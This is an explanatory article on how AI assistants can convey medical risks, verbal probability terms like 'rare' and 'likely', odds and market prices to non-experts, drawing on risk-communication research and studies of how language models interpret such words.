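# How AI assistants should explain probabilities and market odds to non-experts

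## How a probability gets from its source to a reader

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are conversational programs that answer people's questions. People ask them about side effects, test results, tomorrow's weather and next month's election, and the most accurate answer is often a probability. The assistant usually takes that probability from another source, such as a drug trial, a forecast model or a betting market, and has to put it into words that someone without statistical training will understand correctly. Doctors, weather forecasters and bookmakers have long had to do the same, and researchers have studied how their audiences misread the probabilities they give.

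Many of the questions are medical. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% of whom use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Some 22% use them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

A non-expert might type, "My doctor says 3%, should I worry?" Nobody could answer that question as written, because it leaves out what the 3% is a chance of, for whom, and over how long.

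### From the trial to the belief

Suppose the user explains that 3% is the chance of a serious bleed on a new heart drug. The number comes from a trial in which 2,000 people took the drug for a year and 60 had a serious bleed. Another 2,000 took a placebo, and 40 had a serious bleed.

That trial is the source. The assistant takes a figure from it, which could be 3% on the drug, 2% without it, or some measure of the difference. It then chooses a wording, from which the reader forms a belief. A rain forecast, whose source is a computer model of the atmosphere, goes through the same four stages of source, figure, wording and belief, and so does a market price. Distortion is the gap between what the source supports and what the reader ends up believing, and it can arise at any stage.

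Take the source. A trial result is an average over the people who took part, and *Medicines and society* (2025), a paper on overprescribing, warns that individual patients may respond quite differently from the average. If the imaginary trial enrolled mostly people in their fifties, and the user is 82 and has bled before, the trial gives no good reason to write "your risk is 3%". It supports something weaker: about 3% of people like the participants had a serious bleed within a year, and an older person with a history of bleeding may well face more. (Had the researchers miscounted the bleeds, the user would end up misinformed too, but that error sits in the source itself and no choice of words could repair it.)

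An assistant that reads the trial correctly can still mislead through the figure it picks. Bleeds rose from 2% to 3%, which is an absolute increase of one percentage point and a relative increase of 50%. In *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who design decision aids for patients, Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) concluded that relative figures tend to make people perceive a larger risk and understand it less well than absolute figures do. Patients are also often less likely to accept a preventive medicine when they see its benefit in absolute terms, according to *Medicines and society*.

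The assistant then chooses how to word the probability. It might drop the number and call a bleed "an uncommon side effect", which sounds gentler than a statistic but may make the risk seem higher. In *Words or numbers?*, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) reviewed ten randomised trials of written health information and found that readers judged the risk of side effects to be higher when it was described in words than when it was given in numbers.

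Readers can misunderstand a correct probability even when it is stated plainly. Trevena and colleagues give the example of "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", where the 10% is the share of people with pre-diabetes who develop the disease each year. The sentence leaves out the group and the time period, so a reader may take it as a lifetime risk. They also describe patients on fluoxetine, an antidepressant, whose doctor tells them of a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means the share of patients who have a problem, but some patients may think they will have trouble in 30% of their own sexual encounters. Similarly, the user with the heart drug might take 3% a year to mean 3% in total, or 3% with every tablet.

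Readers can also worry too little. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on bone health, reports that patients often interpret a high score from FRAX, a fracture risk calculator, as low or intermediate, even when it is 20% or more. So an assistant cannot fix the problem with a fixed habit such as always adding a little reassurance, because that would help a reader who overestimates a side effect but harm one who dismisses a high risk of fracture.

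Checking that each sentence is true does not catch all of this either. "The drug raises the risk of a serious bleed by 50%" is true of the imaginary trial, but someone who reads only that could conclude that half of all patients bleed. A faithful explanation therefore has to leave readers with accurate beliefs as well as make true statements.

A reader who understands the 3% may not know whether to worry. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* (Herxheimer, 2005) lists four dimensions of any harm: its nature (how bad it is, how long it lasts, whether it reverses), its probability, its importance to the person who suffers it, and what can prevent or reduce it. A clinician ought to know or find out the other three, but only the patient can say how important the harm is to them. Herxheimer's example is tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug that can permanently deepen the voice. Prescribers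 and regulators had treated this as trivial, and most women do not mind it, but for a keen singer it is a disaster. An assistant is in the clinician's position. It can explain what a serious bleed involves, how often it happens and which warning signs to watch for, and it can ask what matters to the user, but it cannot tell from the percentage how worried the user should be.

### What the number can mean

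The 3% in the example is a share of a group. In what philosophers call the frequency interpretation, the probability of a property is how often it occurs within a reference class, which is the set of people, days or events being counted. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, a page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, illustrates this with a die. When the chance of a two is 1/6, the share of twos tends towards 1/6 over many throws. For the drug, the reference class is people like the trial's participants who take it for a year.

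A person belongs to many reference classes. The 82-year-old may also be a woman and a non-smoker with good kidneys, and the share of bleeds may differ in each of those groups. Philosophers have not settled how to choose the right one. *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (Hájek, 2023) discusses the same problem for a person's longevity. Intuitively, all the relevant evidence about the person should determine the class, but it is hard to say which evidence is relevant without already using probabilities. In practice, an assistant uses the closest group with decent data, and the reader needs to know which group that was.

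The base rate is how common something is in the reference class before anyone considers evidence about the individual. In an example from Trevena and colleagues, 30 out of every 10,000 people have colorectal cancer, a base rate of 0.3%. A positive test raises a person's chance of having the disease, but the new probability still depends heavily on that low base rate.

Some probabilities express a degree of belief, meaning how strongly somebody expects a one-off event given what they know. A 60% chance that a certain party wins the 2028 US presidential election is one example. It cannot be the share of 2028 elections that the party wins, because there will be only one. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers and cognitive scientists use subjective probabilities of this kind to model states of opinion, and model learning as updating those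 probabilities. For example, somebody might lower the 60% to 55% after a bad poll for the party.

Because an election happens only once, its result cannot show that a 60% probability was wrong, but a long record of forecasts can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that it rains on about 70 out of 100 days with a 70% forecast of rain. A well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has excellent calibration but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

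Odds express the same information in another form. They compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4 (0.2 / 0.8). Bettors usually reverse this and say "four to one against". That means one chance in five, because there are four ways to lose and one way to win, but it is often misread as one in four. Similarly, a 3% risk is about 32 to 1 against. Bookmakers' odds are also prices that include a profit margin, so converting them directly gives only a first approximation of the probability.

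An event contract is a tradable claim that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract on a party's victory trades at 62 cents, the direct reading is a 62% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 70% expects the contract to return 70 cents on average, so they have reason to buy at 62, and enough such buyers push the price up. Traders who believe the chance is 50% sell and push it down. The resulting price is much closer to a pooled degree of belief than to a share of any reference class. Market odds now appear inside ChatGPT and Google, so people who don't trade see them too.

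### An assistant's confidence is a different number

If an assistant names the country with the most volcanoes and says it is 90% sure, the 90% is about its own answer. If the assistant is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. The 3% for the heart drug is about patients and doesn't depend on any assistant.

People confuse how often something happens with how unsure the assistant is because everyday language uses the same words for both. Say a user describes a mole and the assistant replies that it is "probably harmless". This could mean that most moles of that description turn out to be harmless, or that the description was vague and the assistant is leaning towards one answer. A user who assumes the first when the assistant meant the second will trust a statistic that does not exist.

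A reply can include both the probability a source reports and the assistant's confidence in its memory of that source. For example, the assistant might be 90% sure that it remembers a trial correctly, and the trial might have found a 3% risk. Multiplying the two to get 2.7% would be a mistake, because that assumes the risk is zero if the assistant has misremembered, when it could be higher or lower than 3%.

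The source's estimate is also uncertain. Trevena and colleagues distinguish chance (the randomness of what will happen) from lack of knowledge, such as the imprecision of an estimate. The usual way to express that imprecision is a 95% confidence interval, which for 60 bleeds among 2,000 people runs from roughly 2.3% to 3.8%. This range comes from the size of the trial, so an assistant that passes it on is still reporting about the world and should not merge it with a general remark that AI can make mistakes.

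When there is no outside source for a probability, the assistant is both the source and the explainer. For example, if a user wants a forecast for a local election that has no polls and no market, the assistant can offer only its own degree of belief. But when it explains medical risks or market odds to non-experts, it mainly reports a number that already exists, and the difficulty is helping them understand it.

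### How well people handle numbers

Many readers find even simple percentages hard. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests the numeracy of adults aged 16 to 65. Its *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that 25% of them, on average across participating members, are at or below Level 1 on a scale that runs up to Level 5. According to the survey guide (OECD, 2024), adults at Level 1 can do basic arithmetic with common percentages "such as 25% and 50%". Level 2 includes less common percentages, presumably such as 3%. Level 4 includes calculating and interpreting rates and ratios, which is close to what readers must do to compare 3% with 2%. Only about 14% of adults reach Level 4 or 5.

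People sometimes succeed at tasks above their level. According to the guide's table, someone in the middle of Level 1 gets about a quarter of Level 2 tasks right, and about one in ten at Level 4. A simpler test gives a similar picture. In 2019 the polling company Gallup asked more than 150,000 people in 141 countries whether 10% is bigger than, smaller than or the same as 1 out of 10. *Low numeracy is associated with poor financial well-being around the world* (Bruine de Bruin and Slovic, 2021) found that 32% of people in high-income countries and 76% in low-income countries failed to answer "the same". These figures count people who gave no answer as failing, so they may include a few who knew the answer but didn't give it. Even so, some readers will not follow an assistant that switches from "10%" to "1 in 10" halfway through an answer.

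Professional training does not reliably prevent people from misreading risk figures. *Medicines and society* cites research in which a significant proportion of junior doctors in the UK struggled to pick the better of two treatments from standard risk statistics. The 3% that a user reports from a doctor's visit may therefore already be distorted when it reaches the assistant, so the assistant would be sensible to start by asking exactly what the doctor said.

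People who use chatbots for health are probably somewhat better with numbers than the general population. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of US college graduates use them this way, compared with a still sizable 23% of people with a high school education or less. Among everyone who uses chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and 48% call it somewhat helpful. These ratings don't measure whether people understood the numbers, since those who misread a risk generally don't know it.

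## Words such as "likely" and "rare"

Suppose 3% of people who take a new heart drug have serious bleeding, and an assistant tells a user only that serious bleeding is "common." The user then has to guess how often it happens. If the user guesses 50%, neither of them will find out about the mistake, because the answer doesn't include the actual figure.

Words such as "common" lose some information even when readers understand them correctly. On European drug labels, "common" covers every risk from 1% to just under 10%, so even a pharmacist who knows the definition cannot tell from the word whether the drug harms one in 100 patients or nine in 100.

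Assistants also convert words into numbers, for example when a user asks what "rare" means on a leaflet. When they rewrite someone else's text, they may convert in both directions at once. In *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an April 2026 article from the University of Southern California, Ballon imagines a doctor who notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning 1 or 2%. An AI assistant polishes the note into an email that warns of "a meaningful risk". The doctor sends it unchanged, and the patient thinks about skipping the vaccine. Neither the note nor the email gave a number, so the doctor and patient had nothing to check the new wording against.

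### Two official scales

Some institutions have tried to solve the problem by giving each word a fixed range. The European Medicines Agency, which regulates drugs in the European Union, uses these definitions for side effects:

| Word | Patients who have the side effect |
|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
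| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Not known | The data do not allow an estimate |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, needed words for a different purpose, such as how likely a certain amount of warming is. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out this scale:

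| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The drug-label ranges do not overlap, but many of the climate ranges sit inside one another. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and "likely" rules out only chances below about 66% (the boundaries are meant to be fuzzy). Four of the five drug-label ranges lie below 10%, where every chance counts as "very unlikely" on the climate scale. A 3% chance is therefore correctly called "common" for a side effect and "very unlikely" for a climate outcome.

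"Rare" has another official meaning in the United States. According to Vanderbilt Health, a rare disease affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, or fewer than 1 in 1,650. So an assistant that encounters one of these words has to work out which scale, if any, it came from.

Neither the IPCC nor the European Commission relies on words alone. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors that, when they have enough information, a probability range such as 90–95% is better than the terms in the scale. In a 2009 guideline on drug information, the European Commission gives a model sentence in which liver injury "may occur rarely (less than 1 case per 1,000 patients)", and tells companies not to write that "adverse reactions are normally rare".

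### How people read the words

Patients generally take the drug-label words to mean much higher probabilities than the label intends. In a review by Büchter and colleagues, people who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the matching number. The gap was 32 points for "very common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". Officially, a "rare" side effect affects fewer than 0.1% of patients, so adding 10 points raises the probability more than a hundredfold.

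People often misunderstood numbers too. In the trials that reported this, only 9% to 50% of people who had just read a number gave the right probability afterwards. On average, their guesses were 2 to 20 percentage points too high, compared with 3 to 54 points for people who read words. Two British research groups ran all ten trials, mostly with volunteers and invented scenarios, so the exact gaps may not apply to patients with a real prescription. However, a trial with heart patients in rehabilitation clinics gave similar results.

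People who read numbers also said they were more willing to take the drug than people who read words. The difference was 0.9 points on a six-point scale for "common" side effects and 1.45 points for "very common" ones.

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed a wider set of 33 studies with lay people, published between 1967 and 2020. On average, people took "rare" to mean 10%, "common" 59% and "likely" 72%. But individual answers ran from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common", so one person's "rare" can be more frequent than another person's "common". "Very common" averaged 60%, almost the same as "common", although the two never overlap on a drug label. In two large studies with 1,053 people in total, an average of 70% of participants gave a figure outside the official range.

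Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret a word differently depending on how serious the consequences are. The effect was modest in the health studies, where people, perhaps surprisingly, gave a lower probability to a "rare" severe event (10%) than to a "rare" mild one (14%).

It's not clear that regulators could find better words. Büchter and colleagues suggest that there may be no word that conveys the frequency of a rare side effect. They cite a study in general practice in which patients gave their lowest estimates for "almost never" and "rarely", and those were still 9.9% and 7.5%.

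Some of the overestimation may come from how researchers ask the question, since few people who are asked for a percentage will write 0.05. Andreadis and colleagues describe a study in which 262 women attending breast cancer follow-up had to choose among options from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% chose 1 in 10,000. The highest option was 1 in 100, which ruled out large overestimates, so the result doesn't show that the women would understand the word on a leaflet. But it does suggest that people don't have a fixed idea that "rare" means 10%.

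### How models read the words

An assistant could correct the patient's estimate by supplying the official definition. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested what assistants actually do. In March 2025 they sent simulated patient questions about ten probability words to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 800 prompts for each model. Some questions concerned a severe condition, and some were worded anxiously. Newer versions have since replaced all four models.

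Most answers contained no number. ChatGPT and Gemini left numbers out of about 93% of their answers, Grok out of 76% and Claude out of 31%. A severe condition roughly tripled the odds of an answer without a number, and anxious wording from the patient raised them more than fourfold. Anxious wording also made the answers 69% longer.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to answer with a single probability. The table compares some of the results with the averages for laypeople from Andreadis and colleagues.

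| Word | Drug label | Lay average | Average of the four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 12% | 9.5%, 15% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 36% | 17%, 66% |
| Possible | none | 43% | 30% | 14%, 56% |
| Likely | none | 72% | 69% | 67%, 74% |

The models' average for "rare" is more than 40 times the top of the label's range. Jackson and colleagues conclude that assistants may amplify patients' misunderstandings, but these averages don't fully support that. For "rare", "uncommon" and "common", the models' figures lie between the lay average and the label's range, so a typical answer would reduce a patient's error, though it would also make the large remaining error seem more authoritative.

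Claude's estimate for "common", 16.5%, was the closest to the label's, but it put "uncommon" at 15%, so it almost certainly wasn't using the label's scale. In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word, the estimate shifted significantly when the question sounded more anxious or the condition was more severe, even though the word stayed the same.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) looked beyond medicine, comparing several models with a survey of 123 people on 17 phrases, such as "probable", "we doubt" and "little chance". GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases, and the more advanced GPT-4 on 12. The published version reports differences on 13, according to Ballon. The models agreed with people about "almost certain" and "about even" but agreed less on phrases in between. People took "likely" to mean a probability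 of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it nearer four-fifths.

Switching the question from English to Chinese also moved the median for "we doubt", by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 points for GPT-4. Kejriwal, in Fortune (2026), suggests that such shifts may reflect differences in how speakers of the two languages express uncertainty. If so, an assistant that translates a hedged sentence word for word may change the probability a reader takes from it.

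The most recent of these comparisons, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), covers 19 models, far more than the others. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each rated 11 expressions from 0 to 100 ten times, without context. The paper compares these ratings with averages that the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and their ratings were almost the same as people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models' ratings were usually somewhat higher.

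"Possible" showed the largest gap, with an average of about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people take the word to mean something near zero and others something near 50, so their average describes neither group well. An assistant would do better to avoid the word.

The general upward shift matters most when an assistant does the writing. Suppose a model estimates a 25% chance of a side effect and calls it "unlikely". If readers take "unlikely" to mean 18%, they will worry less than the model's estimate warrants. If the model writes "recovery is unlikely", the same gap will make them too pessimistic. Petridis and colleagues found hints that the shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference was only about two points and they treat it as unproven.

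Asking the models to explain their ratings made most models' ratings steadier but did not remove the shift. In a few cases it made the ratings worse. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes put "impossible" at 50% when it had to give reasons, and once at 90%.

### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also devised a round-trip test that covers both conversions. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best described it. In a separate query they gave the model its own phrase and asked what number it stood for. If a model turns 30 into "unlikely" and then rates "unlikely" at 20, its error on that trip is 10 points. Each model made 150 trips, and its score is the average error:

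average error = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the starting number on trip i, yᵢ is the number that comes back, and N is 150.

To judge a score, it helps to know what a useless model would get. A model that always came back with 50 would have an average error of 25, because numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100 lie 25 points from the middle on average. A perfectly consistent model would not reach zero either, since it has only so many phrases. If only k different numbers ever come back, the best possible average error is 25/k. (Divide the scale into k equal stretches, each 100/k wide, and let the model always return the midpoint of the right stretch. The average distance from the midpoint is a quarter of the width.)

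GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so the lowest error it could have had was 1.7 points. Its actual error was 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 6.6 points, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error of 15. Four small models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral 7B, had errors of 26 to 28 points and would have done better answering 50 every time.

A good score shows only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that turned 40% into "rare" and "rare" back into 40% would pass the test but mislead nearly every reader. The test also used whole numbers, which leaves out nearly all risks below 1%, where three of the five drug-label ranges lie.

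A model's choice of word for a probability is hard to grade because people would disagree about the right answer. In one question, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked it to describe the chance that the next one would be below 99, using a term such as "almost certainly", "likely" or "maybe". Both "likely" and "maybe" are defensible for 12 out of 20, so the researchers checked whether the answers were consistent across related questions. GPT-4 beat random guessing on all four of their measures but fell well short of a perfect score on most, partly because it often kept the same word when the probability rose.

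*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models a larger version of this task. Each prediction was a set of 100 slightly different estimates of one risk, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for a flood, simulating the output of a prediction program. The model picked one of the seven IPCC terms for likelihood, and one of seven phrases from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain" for how firm the prediction was. The researchers used 100 such predictions in six settings, including cancer, gambling and restaurant tips, and repeated each test ten times.

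The main score compares pairs of predictions that received different words and counts how often the stronger word went with the higher value. It then subtracts points for words the model never used. A perfect score is 1. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and chose the same word every time it was given the same prediction. The other models scored between 0.18 and 0.78. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40, because the models kept using phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data.

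The researchers conclude that the models have difficulty choosing the words, rather than working out the statistics from 100 raw numbers. When the researchers ran the test again with the summary figures in the prompt, no model improved.

The score of 0.37 is probably too harsh. The researchers measured certainty by a setting called k, which is roughly the amount of evidence behind a prediction, but the spread of the estimates also depends on where they are centred. The standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points when k is 50 and the most likely value is 5%, and about 4 points when k is 150 and the most likely value is 55%. A model that rated the first set as more certain because it is tighter would lose marks. When the researchers scored against the spread instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57. That is still much worse than its score for choosing likelihood words, so an assistant that uses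 "likely" sensibly may still be poor at conveying doubt about the number itself.

### Why the results seem to disagree

GPT-5.4 looks nearly perfect on likelihood words in one study, but in other studies, models differ from people on most phrases or miss the official meaning of "rare" by a factor of 40. These results are compatible because the studies use different standards.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' main score measures whether a model puts the words in the right order. A model that called every chance of 75% or more "virtually certain" could still get a perfect 1 if it used the other six terms in order for lower chances. In a further check, GPT-5.4's choices were also close to published expert ranges, off by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other models' were off by 0.24 to 0.41. The researchers leave open whether lay readers would understand GPT-5.4's words as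 intended.

Both Tang and colleagues and Petridis and colleagues measure agreement with ordinary usage, which varies with the people surveyed. "Possible" averages 43% in the health studies and 37% in the older general ones. Jackson and colleagues' models gave figures below 43%, and Petridis and colleagues' models gave figures above 37%, but the two studies also used different models, and some models were answering a patient while others rated the word on its own.

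For some words, an official scale conflicts with ordinary usage, and no model can follow both. "Rare" means 10% in ordinary usage but less than 0.1% on the official scale.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine whether a model's hedges show how often its answers are correct. They report that models often use "possible" when they are much less uncertain than people who use the word. This finding is about a model's confidence in its own answers, so it is weak evidence of how well an assistant would describe a 3% risk of bleeding.

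When an assistant explains a word such as "rare" or "likely" from a leaflet or a climate report, it should use the scale that the writer used. When it chooses the word itself, it should base the choice on how the reader will interpret it, and for a risk of 1 in 5,000 there may be no suitable word.

### Should the number always come first?

A simple rule would be to give the number every time and put the word second. Büchter and colleagues recommend numbers for side effects whenever possible, and most patients seem to want them. A majority preferred numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues found. But doctors often leave numbers out. In one survey, only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists said they routinely used them when discussing screening tests.

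Presenting numbers more clearly, or giving fewer of them, seems safer than using words for the many adults who struggle with percentages. A person who finds 3% hard to use is not obviously better off with "common", which may suggest 59%. Still, a slim majority in the other two groups preferred words, and a list of twenty side effects with twenty figures is hard for anybody to read. Büchter and colleagues accept that words may still have a role for readers who struggle with percentages.

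Putting the word after the number may also do harm. In a small trial with 100 participants, Büchter and colleagues saw signs that adding the drug-label word weakened the number's effect, but they urge caution because they made the comparison after the fact. A later randomised trial by Knapp, Gardner and Woolf, listed by Andreadis and colleagues, found that combining words and numbers increased the perceived risk of side effects among 339 users of a cancer information website. Both trials concern drug-label terms, whose probabilities readers overestimate the most, so a word whose everyday meaning fits the number better might do less harm.

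An assistant should give the number first and add a word such as "common" only when there is a good reason to, for example if the user has already seen it. The assistant could write that about 3 in 100 people like those in the trial had a serious bleed within a year, and that the leaflet calls this "common" because on European labels the word means anything from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10.

When the source contains only a word, the assistant doesn't have the number that the rule requires. If the word comes from an official scale, the assistant can give the whole range. In an IPCC report, "likely" means a chance of 66% to 100%, and giving only the midpoint, 83%, would invent precision. "Not known" on a drug label has no range, and the assistant should make clear that it does not mean "very rare".

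A doctor who calls a side effect "rare" may not be using any scale. In Ballon's article, Kejriwal advises that a system should ask what the person means by such a word, or at least show how it is interpreting the word. If the patient doesn't know what the doctor meant, the assistant can say that "rare" on a European label means fewer than 1 in 1,000, that the doctor may have been speaking more loosely, and that it is worth asking for the figure.

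## Percentages, frequencies and the wording of risks

Giving a number avoids the ambiguity of words such as "rare", but the assistant still has to decide how to present it. For a 3% risk of bleeding while taking a drug, the assistant has to state which group of people the figure describes and over what period. It can write the risk as 3%, "3 in 100" or "1 in 33", compare it with the risk without the drug in several ways, and count either the people who bleed or the people who don't. The group comes first, because a reader who gets it wrong will misunderstand the risk in any format.

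### What the number is a share of

Researchers have studied this mistake most closely in weather forecasts. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). The options were that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

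When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain, they mean that it will rain on 30% of days with that forecast. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers surveyed chose that answer, but only a fifth to a third of respondents in the European cities did. Most of the Europeans preferred "30% of the time", and they tended to rate the correct answer as the worst of the three options. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". When respondents explained the forecast in their own words, several said it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

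People who read a chance of rain as a share of the time or area expect rain for certain and wonder only how long it will last or where it will fall. In a survey of 1,004 people in Germany, reported in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020), 23% chose the share of days, which is the correct reading, and 47% chose the share of the area. Even among 144 experts at the German weather service, 21% chose the area. Someone who makes that mistake will think a 30% forecast was wrong if the whole area stays dry, although that should happen often.

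It is understandable, though, that some people take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the area. The US National Weather Service defines the probability as the chance of measurable rain at any given point in the forecast area. If forecasters were certain that showers would cover 30% of a county but had no idea which part, every point would have a 30% chance. They would also give 30% if they expected a 30% chance of rain across the whole county and otherwise none. The difference matters to someone who manages the whole county's drains, but not to someone planning a garden party, whose chance of rain is 30% either way.

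The survey results also depend on the answers people can choose from. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a 1980 study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, in which only 3% chose the share of time and 3% the share of the area. The other two options were longer and more carefully worded. One was rain at any one point, such as your house, and the other, which most people wrongly chose, was rain somewhere in the area.

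Misunderstanding the forecast may not change what people do. In the five-city survey, people who understood it would take an umbrella when the chance of rain reached 56% on average, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area.

The same mistake can matter more with medicines, as it did for the fluoxetine patients who expected problems in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that their psychiatrist instead began telling patients that three to five out of every 10 people he prescribed it to had such a problem, and that patients then seemed more at ease. He had both switched to a count and named the group, so we can't tell which change helped, though people often cite the story in favour of counts over percentages. "Between 30% and 50% of my patients" might have worked just as well.

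Hearing more forecasts doesn't seem to teach people much. Those who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to understand them (a correlation of 0.2). Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class every time and ruling out the likely misunderstandings. An assistant could write, "When forecasters say 30%, it rains at a given spot on about 3 days in 10. The 30% doesn't measure how long or how heavily it will rain."

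### Percentages or counts

Advice on communicating risk often recommends counts of people over percentages. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, for example, describes statements such as "X out of 100 people like you" as consistently easier to understand. It calls these natural frequencies. In the research it cites as support, even children could use new evidence to update a probability when given natural frequencies, but they failed when given conditional probabilities.

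That research is about combining several numbers, for example to work out what a positive test result means. Natural frequencies help with that task, but a reader who sees "3 in 100 people had a serious bleed" has nothing to combine. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a large review of experiments on health numbers, uses "natural frequencies" only for sets of numbers from the same pool of patients, partly because looser use of the term has made findings look contradictory.

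The review found no clear advantage for either percentages or frequencies in stating a single chance. In one of its more credible experiments, people identified percentages in a table of drug facts more accurately than rates such as 30 per 1,000, or than both formats together. Another experiment found no difference in how well people remembered percentages and rates, and two more found differences in opposite directions. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* describes a trial of short summaries of medical evidence, which also found no significant difference in comprehension when readers had to convert percentages to frequencies or the reverse.

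Trevena and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2013. They consider either percentages or counts suitable for a single chance, see no advantage in giving both, and think percentages may be better for comparing two separate risks, because each risk is then a single number. So the claim that counts are always clearer goes beyond the evidence. The main practical advantage of counts may be that it is hard to write "3 in 100" without adding "people", whereas "a 3% risk" sounds complete without a group.

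Counts may also make a risk feel larger. The second part of the review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), rates the evidence as strong that people worry equally about a percentage and the matching number in 100. But Trevena and colleagues cite studies in which counts seemed higher, especially to people who struggle with numbers. A more recent paper, *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, reports that counts made side effects seem more likely in three of four imaginary cases. (Nocebo side effects are ones that people have because they expect them.)

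Counts may bring real people to mind. In *Words and numbers*, Fallon, Bargary and colleagues (2024) asked 203 medical and journalism students in Ireland which format they preferred, and one said that hearing about "10 people" brought to mind close friends and family. Among the journalism students, 36% preferred percentages, compared with 18% of the medical students, but students scored about the same on a numeracy test whichever format they preferred. An assistant can ask which format a user likes, but it can't tell from the answer which one the user understands best.

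The evidence against "1 in 33" is stronger. Ancker and colleagues found 22 comparisons of the "1 in X" format with other formats. In 16 of them, "1 in X" made the risk seem larger or more worrying, at least under some conditions, and the other six showed no such effect. The effect appears even when the alternative is also a count, so "1 in 12" seems a larger risk than "3 in 36". *1-in-X bias* concludes from experiments with 975 adults that people who see the format actually overestimate the risk.

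"1 in X" is the most common format for medical probabilities and frequencies on the website of Britain's National Health Service. *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios*, by Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, reports that it accounts for 45.7% of them. An assistant that copies the wording of a health website will often copy this format too.

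The format also makes risks harder to compare. The 3% and 2% risks of bleeding become 1 in 33 and 1 in 50, so the smaller risk has the larger number. Writing them as "3 in 100" and "2 in 100" avoids this problem. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better when the denominators match, and Trevena and colleagues add that a denominator of 100 is easier to understand and remember than one of 10,000.

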